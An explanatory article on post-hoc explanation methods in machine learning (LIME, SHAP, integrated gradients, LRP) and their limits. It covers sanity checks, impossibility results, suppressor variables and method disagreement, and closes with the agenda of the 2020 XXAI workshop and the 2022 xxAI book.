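# Beyond explainable AI: the xxAI agenda and the debate over what should follow post-hoc explanations

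## What post-hoc explanations are and where the name xxAI comes from

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of complex models understandable to people. Most of its methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain the outputs of an existing model, often with a heatmap that colours the parts of an image that counted for or against the model's answer. A 2020 workshop called XXAI led to a book in 2022. The workshop's organisers and the book's editors argued that the field should explain more kinds of model, give richer forms of explanation, and use explanations to improve models. Some other researchers want models that people can follow without a separate explainer, while others study the internal workings of networks. Still others would verify AI systems instead of explaining them, or would start from the people who need an explanation.

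### Deep networks and their parameters

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and gives out a score for each class it knows. For a photograph, the inputs $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ are the brightness values of the pixels, and the score for "lighthouse" measures the evidence that the picture shows a lighthouse. The class with the highest score wins. A deep network computes these scores in a chain of layers:

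$$f(x) = f_L(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))$$

Each neuron, or unit in a layer, multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, or parameters, until the network's scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

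In a simple enough model, the parameters show the reasons for an output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear forecast of someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. A person who puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second will get 1,050 and 100 respectively. Anyone with the formula can work out that the first investment contributes more, even though the second has the larger weight.

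A deep network can't be read this way. Each pixel affects the score along many paths, and whether a path is open depends on which ReLUs are at zero, which in turn depends on all the other pixels. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, add that some neurons respond to only a few inputs while others respond to most of them, so a score mixes very local effects with very general ones. They also describe a test on video of an athlete lifting a barbell, in which the network's score for "barbell" changed slowly from frame to frame while the gradient, the slope of that score with respect to the pixels, fluctuated noisily.

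A model can do well on test data for reasons that would not hold on other data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94% of unseen posts right. The explanation of one output gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class, a pattern that would not hold outside that collection of posts.

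### The basic terms

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's behaviour produced by a separate procedure after training. With a model that is interpretable by design, such as a short linear formula, people can follow the computation itself. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) reports that most explainable AI methods still focus on model outputs and that many are post hoc.

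A local explanation concerns one output for one input, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole. One global technique, activation maximisation, searches for the input that gives a class its highest possible score. Samek and colleagues point out that this idealised input does little to explain why the model gave a particular borderline case the score it did.

The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one output. Samek and colleagues show one for a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. For a sample with a low predicted strength, the scores indicate that a low cement content and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a large amount of blast furnace slag raised it somewhat. When the features are pixels, the scores can be drawn over the image as a heatmap, typically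 with red for evidence in favour of the class and blue for evidence against it.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as how much more cement would have raised the predicted strength above a required level.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It does not depend on how sensible the explanation looks. A faithful explanation of a bad model will look odd, as the explanation of the newsgroup classifier did.

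### How five methods assign scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method behind the newsgroup example, needs nothing from the model except its outputs. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. Copies that stay close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the results, choosing its coefficients to minimise

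$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it kept, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original input $x$. A cap on the number of parts with non-zero coefficients keeps the result short enough to read. Those coefficients are the explanation. Strictly, then, LIME explains a stand-in for the model, and the explanation is only as good as the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues gave an example of a poor fit themselves: if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason.

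SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the group $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

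The term in square brackets is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to a group $S$ that lacks it. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula is therefore equivalent to adding the features one at a time, recording how much the output changes when $i$ is added, and averaging that change over all orderings.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's output among its features that has three properties. The scores and a fixed base value add up to the model's output; a missing feature scores zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score does not fall. They also found a set of weights under which LIME's regression returns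 Shapley values. They used this regression to estimate the values from a sample of feature groups, because the number of groups doubles with every added feature.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, and the formula does not specify how to treat an absent feature, so whoever applies it has to choose a method. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output given the features that are present. Baseline Shapley, a variant named in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), sets each absent feature to a fixed reference value, such as zero. Two programs that use different methods can therefore report different Shapley values for the same output.

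Gradient-times-input is much cheaper. The gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For a linear model, this is the weight times the input, the same calculation that gave 1,050 and 100 in the investment example. The method can fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the output even though it is the only input.

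Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has travelled:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

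On the flat function this gives the correct total of 1, because the path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope before it reaches the plateau. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's own layers. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output score, call it relevance, and hand it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, neuron $k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that feeds it the amount

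$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \cdot \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight on the connection. Suppose a neuron holds a relevance of 10 and received 3 from one neuron and 2 from another. They inherit 6 and 4. Had it received 6 and −1, they would inherit 12 and −2, so a neuron that pulled against the result gets a negative share. Either way the shares add up to 10, and in a network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) the total stays the same all the way down.

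The basic rule becomes unstable when the sum in the denominator is close to zero, so later versions add a small stabilising term or favour positive contributions. LRP is a family of rules, and users have to pick the ones that suit their network, but it is fast. On VGG-16, a standard image network, Samek and colleagues produced about 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 using integrated gradients and 2.4 by covering one patch of the image at a time.

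### The same output, different scores

These methods can give different results even for a function of two features. One example is $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ at the point $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline.

The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3$, and multiplying it by $x_1 = 2$ gives 6. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2$, and multiplying it by $x_2 = 3$ also gives 6. The gradient-times-input attributions therefore sum to 12, although the output is 6.

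The output is 6 when both $x_1$ and $x_2$ are present and 0 otherwise, so the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 6. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 6 = 3$.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line $(2t, 3t)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $3t$, which rises from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the attribution to $x_1$ is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $x_2$ averages 1, so the attribution to $x_2$ is $3 \times 1 = 3$.

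The gap comes from the multiplication. Setting either feature to zero while the other keeps its value removes the whole output. Gradient-times-input assigns that full loss to both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it counts their joint effect twice. Shapley values and integrated gradients must add up to the change from the baseline, so they split the 6 between the two features. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision transformers, proves that the same doubling occurs whenever a network multiplies two parts whose own scores add up correctly. It corrects this by scaling the two gradient terms by factors that sum to one. With a factor of one half for each, the scores in the example are 3 and 3.

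LRP doesn't give a single result here because it needs a network, not just a formula. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it can produce different scores for two networks that give the same output for every input.

The disagreement disappears on a purely linear model with no constant term and a baseline of zero, where all the gradient and Shapley scores above match, as do basic LRP scores. Some of this agreement also holds in deep networks, since Ancona and colleagues proved that one common form of LRP equals gradient-times-input when every nonlinearity is a ReLU.

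Shapley values and integrated gradients no longer give the same scores once the function is less symmetrical. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) works through $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, again with a baseline of zero. The right-hand column shows the scores that the paper's formulas give at $(2, 3)$.

| Method | $x_1 x_2$ (output 6) | $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$ (output 20) |
|---|---|---|
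| Gradient-times-input | 6 and 6 | 20 and 36 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 8 and 12 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 11 and 9 |

Both of the lower rows add up to 20, but they rank the features in opposite order. The product term $x_1 x_2^2$ is worth 18 at this point. Shapley values split it equally, while integrated gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, giving one part to $x_1$ and two parts to $x_2$. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) derives this proportional rule for any product of powers and favors it over the equal split, arguing that the two features clearly do not play equal roles in a function like $x_1^{100} x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either, although one of the methods was their own. Which feature mattered more therefore depends on a convention for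 dividing joint effects, and a heatmap does not show which convention was used.

### From the DARPA programme to the xxAI book

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, did much to popularise the phrase "explainable AI" through a programme of that name, which it ran from 2017. Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI Methods*, credit the agency with coining the term, but call it a new name for a very old scientific quest to answer questions of why. The main attribution methods appeared around the same time: LRP in 2015, LIME in 2016, and integrated gradients and SHAP in 2017.

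In 2019 Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller and colleagues published a survey volume, *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*. Readers had downloaded it more than 300,000 times by May 2022, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2022), the Berlin institute where Samek heads the AI department. Samek and Müller had also helped invent LRP, so some of the people calling for research to go beyond heatmaps had made them popular.

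That call took shape on 18 July 2020 at the workshop "XXAI: Extending Explainable AI Beyond Deep Models and Classifiers", held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual meetings. The extra X may stand for "extending". The page for ICML's *XXAI* lists the programme under three headings: explaining beyond deep-network classifiers, explaining beyond heatmaps, and "explaining beyond explaining".

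In 2022 Springer published *xxAI - Beyond Explainable AI*, a book of revised and extended papers from the workshop. Its six editors were Andreas Holzinger, Randy Goebel, Ruth Fong, Taesup Moon, Müller and Samek. The 397-page book is free to read under an open licence and covers law, fairness and climate science as well as image and language processing.

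## Why post-hoc explanations can misrepresent a model

Researchers were testing heatmaps for faithfulness well before the xxAI book appeared, and some popular methods did badly. A few produced nearly the same heatmap whatever the network had learned. With nearly every attribution method, people also use the scores to draw unsupported conclusions about other inputs or about the world outside the model.

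### Heatmaps of randomised networks

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter-randomisation test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the label-randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can only memorise the shuffled labels, and it reproduced more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images.

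Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, so they passed. Grad-CAM also passed. It uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies small filters across the whole image) to mark a coarse region. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive pictures. It failed because those pictures stayed nearly the same however many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation heatmaps, also failed.

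The results for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input depended on how one compared the heatmaps. With several blocks of an image classifier randomised, both heatmaps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. When Adebayo and colleagues included the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still looks like the picture. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model, produced images strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. Someone judging a heatmap by eye could therefore mistake the outline of the object for evidence about the network.

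In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected to using the parameter test to rank methods. The group included Samek and Müller, whose own method, LRP, scores poorly on it. The group's first objection was that the test rewards noise. It scores methods highest when their heatmaps change most after randomisation, and the group proved that heatmaps of unrelated random dots would score extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score well.

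They also argued that a faithful heatmap should partly survive randomisation. Random weights in the top layers leave the lower layers intact, and if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the output cannot depend on it. Strong signals also tend to remain strong. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights happen to give the active group a positive total contribution, then by the formula in their theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In ResNet-34, an image network with connections that skip over layers, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated, so the network had changed less than the test assumes.

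Binder and colleagues got a different ranking of the methods when they tested faithfulness another way. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image one by one with blurred copies and recorded how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that this occlusion test is also flawed, because a partly blurred photograph is not a realistic input either. They still accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect a heatmap at all.

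Guided backpropagation would fail even that check on ordinary photographs, but Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the failure to the photographs. If an image contains a single centred object, a trained network should rely on that object, and an untrained network may respond to it too, so the two heatmaps can look alike even when the method is working properly. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks without this overlap. In one, each input was a pair of pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task.

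This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. The method is still not useful on ordinary photographs, because someone looking at a plausible heatmap can't tell whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass a carefully designed check, so the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

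### The impossibility theorem

A heatmap that passes these checks depends on the model in some way, but users usually want to know something more specific. Someone who learns that income added to their loan score may want to know whether a higher income would raise it further. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer such questions.

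Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which in its general form uses the average output over the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline, which may be a single input or a whole dataset. The other property, linearity, applies to a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then receive the score that its own function would have given it alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

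The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. A black image or a training set with varied examples normally meets the baseline condition. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

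Suppose that a user has a rule for reading the scores, such as "if the score is positive, a higher value of this feature will raise the output". The rule has a sensitivity, the chance that it detects the behaviour when it is present, and a specificity, the chance that it correctly reports its absence. Both are worst-case figures over all models in the class. The theorem states that for any rule that uses only the attribution,

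$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule can beat guessing.

Two functions of a single feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & x \le \tfrac12 \\ 3 - 2x & x > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But at $x = 1$, $f$ is rising and $h$ is falling. If $x$ were income, the two models would give it the same score, but advice on how to raise the output would be opposite. The proof generalises this construction by showing that a sufficiently rich class of models contains one with any given combination of score and behaviour near the input.

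The theorem concerns the worst case, so SHAP might still work on the networks that people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on the images. The image result is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns single pixels and people normally read heatmaps by region.

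Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival results. A value of zero doesn't establish that, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.

The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods recover the behaviour exactly. Nor does it cover the plain gradient, which is reliable for sufficiently small changes. A user can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For one feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give the sensitivity of such a test after $n$ runs as

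$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the change in the feature, $\varepsilon$ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and $L$ limits how steeply the model can change. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten pixels of a watermark the authors estimate about 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%. That is slow for a heatmap but feasible for someone with one definite question and free access to the model.

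### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked a more general question: does an explanation reveal anything about the model's behaviour beyond the output it explains? They start from the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that the user considers possible. Once the user knows the output at $x_0$, only some of these functions remain. An explanation may exclude more:

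$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : g \text{ has the same explanation at } x_0\}$$

The explanation is informative if it narrows the possible outputs on other data. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random sample of inputs, the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. This is a weak requirement, because even a small restriction close to $x_0$ satisfies it.

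A gradient is an informative explanation for linear functions, because the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. If the function may also contain tiny wiggles, the gradient at a point $x_0$ can take any value while the outputs elsewhere stay the same, so it gives no useful information about the rest of the function. Günther and colleagues proved similar results for four kinds of explanation. One is the anchor, a rule such as "income above 40,000 and age under 50" together with the share of matching inputs that get the same label as $x_0$.

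| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is bounded and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
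| Counterfactual: some input with the other label | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees with a fixed maximum depth |
| Counterfactual: the nearest such input | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is surprising because SHAP uses the model's outputs over much of the input space. But its scores at $x_0$ depend only on the overall average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A sufficiently deep tree can isolate each of the user's other data points in a tiny leaf that contains no such inputs, then assign those points any outputs while keeping the SHAP scores fixed. More explanations do not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

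A nearest counterfactual avoids the problem because every input closer to $x_0$ has the same label as $x_0$. In practice, programs search for a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so a closer input may have a different label.

This work also clarifies the exception that Bilodeau and colleagues made for gradients. A gradient is accurate for small enough changes, but the user does not know how small without a limit on how fast the gradient can vary. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations should come with information about the model's complexity or stability. They favour a conjecture that useful local explanations exist for every input only if the model is already simple.

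Günther and colleagues use a strict standard, under which an explanation counts only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. A developer might be content to learn that the behaviour is unlikely, and a training procedure doesn't pick freely from all possible trees. Their proofs apply to tabular data, not yet to images or text, and they leave reasoning from probabilities to future research. But an applicant who has to take a lender's explanation on trust can reasonably ask for certainty.

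### Features that help without being informative

An attribution can describe a model perfectly and still give a false impression of the world. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, show this with suppressor variables: features that have no statistical association with the target but improve predictions by removing noise from another feature. Their simplest example, with one sign changed, works like a pair of microphones. The first records a voice $z$ together with engine noise $n$, and the second records only the engine:

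$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The voice and the noise are independent, so the second recording alone is useless for predicting $z$. Yet the perfect model uses it:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

When $z = 1$ and $n = 2$, the inputs are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the output is 1. Gradient-times-input gives scores of 3 and −2. Because the model is linear, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline give the same scores. By itself, $x_2$ carries no evidence about $z$, so a reader would be wrong to take the −2 to mean that a high $x_2$ is evidence of a low $z$.

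A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, and the ratio of the suppressor's optimal weight to the informative feature's is $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the amounts of noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the correlation is 0.5 and the informative feature has ten times as much noise as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is five times as large as the informative feature's and opposite in sign.

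Such variables are plausible in medicine. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would then use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who knows that age has nothing to do with the disease might see a high score for age and reject a sound model. Audits for discrimination have the same problem. A hiring model may use sex as evidence about performance or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature, and an auditor can't tell which from a non-zero score alone.

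Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method can serve its usual purposes only if a non-zero score implies a statistical association between the feature and the target. Gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all lack this property. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data with known informative features once the data contained suppressors. Occlusion tests do not expose the problem, because removing $x_2$ does make the predictions worse. Using a simple model does not avoid it either, since the model in the example is already about as simple as possible.

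A good reply to this criticism is that the score of −2 correctly reflects the formula's subtraction of $x_2$. If someone removed the second microphone and kept the rest of the formula, the output would be 3 instead of 1. A score of zero would mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines importance as association with the target, and that choice of definition already implies that $x_2$ does not matter.

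Even the claim that the model depends on $x_2$ needs qualification. If a programmer changes $x_2$ and leaves $x_1$ alone, the output changes. But if the engine gets louder, $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together and the output stays the same. The attribution describes the effect of the programmer's change. Which change matters depends on the question, and we can't tell from the scores alone, because the same formula would give the same 3 and −2 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent and each carried information about the target.

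An explanation that also uses the data can distinguish the two situations. The Pattern approach, which Haufe helped develop for linear models, measures how each feature varies together with the model's output. In the microphone example, $x_2$ does not vary with the output, so it scores zero. Because Pattern measures only association, the engineer who wants to know which inputs the formula uses still needs the ordinary attribution.

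### Dependent features and unrealistic inputs

Suppressors are one case of a wider problem with features that depend on one another. Molnar and colleagues discuss it in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, a chapter of the xxAI book. Many explanation methods change one feature while holding the others fixed. If the features are a person's height and weight, this can produce a two-metre adult who weighs 30 kilograms. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's output for this person is an extrapolation, but the explanation method treats it like any other output.

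Two models that give the same output on every real input can still receive different SHAP scores. As an extreme case, suppose that two features always have the same value, with an average of 1, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. At an input where both features equal 3, the common version of SHAP, which fills in absent features independently of the others, gives $f$ the scores 2 and 0 and gives $g$ the scores 0 and 2. The scores differ only because this version evaluates the models on combinations of feature values that never occur. Günther and colleagues proved a stronger result for data that lie on such a diagonal. They showed that changing a model only away from the data can produce any SHAP scores the model class permits, without altering any real prediction.

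Restricting the calculation to realistic combinations can also misrepresent the model. If SHAP fills in the absent feature based on the value of the present one, both features in the example score 1 for the model $f = x_1$, although $f$ never uses $x_2$. Molnar and colleagues therefore treat the two versions as answers to different questions. The unrestricted version is closer to the formula, while the restricted version also reflects relationships in the data.

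The same chapter warns against reading explanations causally. If a model predicts an illness from a symptom, a lower value for the symptom would reduce the predicted risk, but Haufe and colleagues point out that treating the symptom need not affect the illness. Counterfactual explanations are especially easy to misread this way because they recommend a change. The change would alter the model's output, but whether it would also help the patient depends on causal knowledge that neither the model nor the explanation contains.

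Unrealistic inputs also make deliberate deception possible, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) demonstrated. Both methods query the model on altered copies of an input, and those copies often look different from real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart and used it to choose between two models. Inputs classified as real went to a discriminatory model that used only a sensitive attribute such as race, while those classified as altered went to a harmless model. Because LIME and SHAP mostly queried the harmless model, they could attribute the decisions about real people to an innocuous feature.

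Gradient-based methods are vulnerable to a related attack. In *Fairwashing explanations with off-manifold detergent* (2020), Anders and colleagues, including Müller, showed that a model's owner can alter its gradients in directions that lead away from the data while barely changing its behaviour on real inputs. They also proposed a defence that removes those directions from the explanation. Because these attacks require someone who controls the model and wants to mislead, they are little evidence that explanations mislead developers examining their own networks. They are a serious problem, though, for a regulator who relies on explanations supplied by the company under investigation.

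### When methods disagree

Even without an attack, a provider may be able to pick a convenient explanation from several honest ones. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Krishna and colleagues compared popular explanation methods on the same models and inputs. They measured, for instance, how many top-ranked features two explanations shared and whether those features had the same order and sign. The methods often disagreed, and practitioners tended to choose between them using rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

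How much two explanations disagree depends on how disagreement is measured. In the earlier example $x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on which features matter and on their signs, but rank them in opposite orders. This doesn't affect a user who only wants to know whether a feature played any part, but a user who has to report the main reason for a decision would get two different answers.

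Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, since a gradient and a comparison with a baseline measure different things. Quality measures have not resolved these disagreements. Haufe and colleagues note that the measures also rank methods inconsistently, so the developers of a new method can choose one that favours it. Randomisation and occlusion tests, for example, give conflicting assessments of guided backpropagation.

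### What a post-hoc explanation can still establish

Most of these critics do not want to abandon post-hoc methods. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, which a developer needs to know to remove unused inputs. Günther and colleagues say that their results do not make explanations useless, and that explanations are suitable for debugging and exploring data. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want to replace the field's present aims, but even they grant that its tools help with debugging.

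People who use the methods also report benefits. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly and 32.4% moderately. The sample is small, and people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. The same share, 44.1%, said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

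Post-hoc explanations are most defensible as a source of hypotheses that someone then tests on the model. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier highlighted the word "Posting". A developer can delete the word from a few hundred messages, count how many classifications change, and check how often the word occurs in each class. The conclusion then rests on those counts, so a misleading explanation only wastes some time. These tests require access to the model and often to the data, which a rejected loan applicant usually lacks.

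## What the xxAI agenda proposed

The organisers of the XXAI workshop rated heatmaps more highly than critics such as Bilodeau and Haufe do. In their description of the event for ICML, they counted "robust heatmap-based explanations" of deep-network classifiers among the field's important successes. They wanted to extend explainable AI without rejecting post-hoc methods. Some of their proposals use existing attribution methods for image classifiers on other kinds of models or for other purposes, while others have little to do with attribution.

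### Aims of the workshop and the book

Montavon (2020) noted in a workshop talk called *XAI Beyond Classifiers* that explainable AI had mainly dealt with supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. But much of machine learning does not involve classification. A shop may sort its customers into groups that nobody has defined in advance, and a robot may learn to walk by trial and error. People who rely on such models have the same reasons to want explanations as the users of a classifier.

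The organisers asked for more structured explanations, including dialogue, that would suit the people who read them. Even for a classifier, a heatmap only marks the parts of an image that mattered. It can't show a relation between them, such as one object being to the left of another. It also doesn't show a rejected loan applicant what to do next.

The editors also wanted explanations to have some practical effect. Fraunhofer HHI said in its announcement of the book that earlier research had concentrated on explaining the decisions of black-box models, and that several chapters take the next step, towards a better model. One aim in the book's published description is "a more systematic use of explainable AI to improve models in diverse applications". Another aim was to find out how current methods fall short and what kind of theory the field needs.

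The workshop also included skeptical work. *Poster Session 1* (Samek, 2020) lists Molnar and colleagues' work on pitfalls, which later became a chapter of the book, and Macdonald and colleagues' poster "Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard". *Poster Session 2* (Samek, 2020) includes neural additive models, which are interpretable by design.

### Why a point belongs to a cluster

Clustering divides data into groups without using labels. In k-means, one of the best-known methods, each cluster has a centre, and every data point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre. A retailer can use it to find groups of similar customers, but the result does not show which features put a particular customer in their group.

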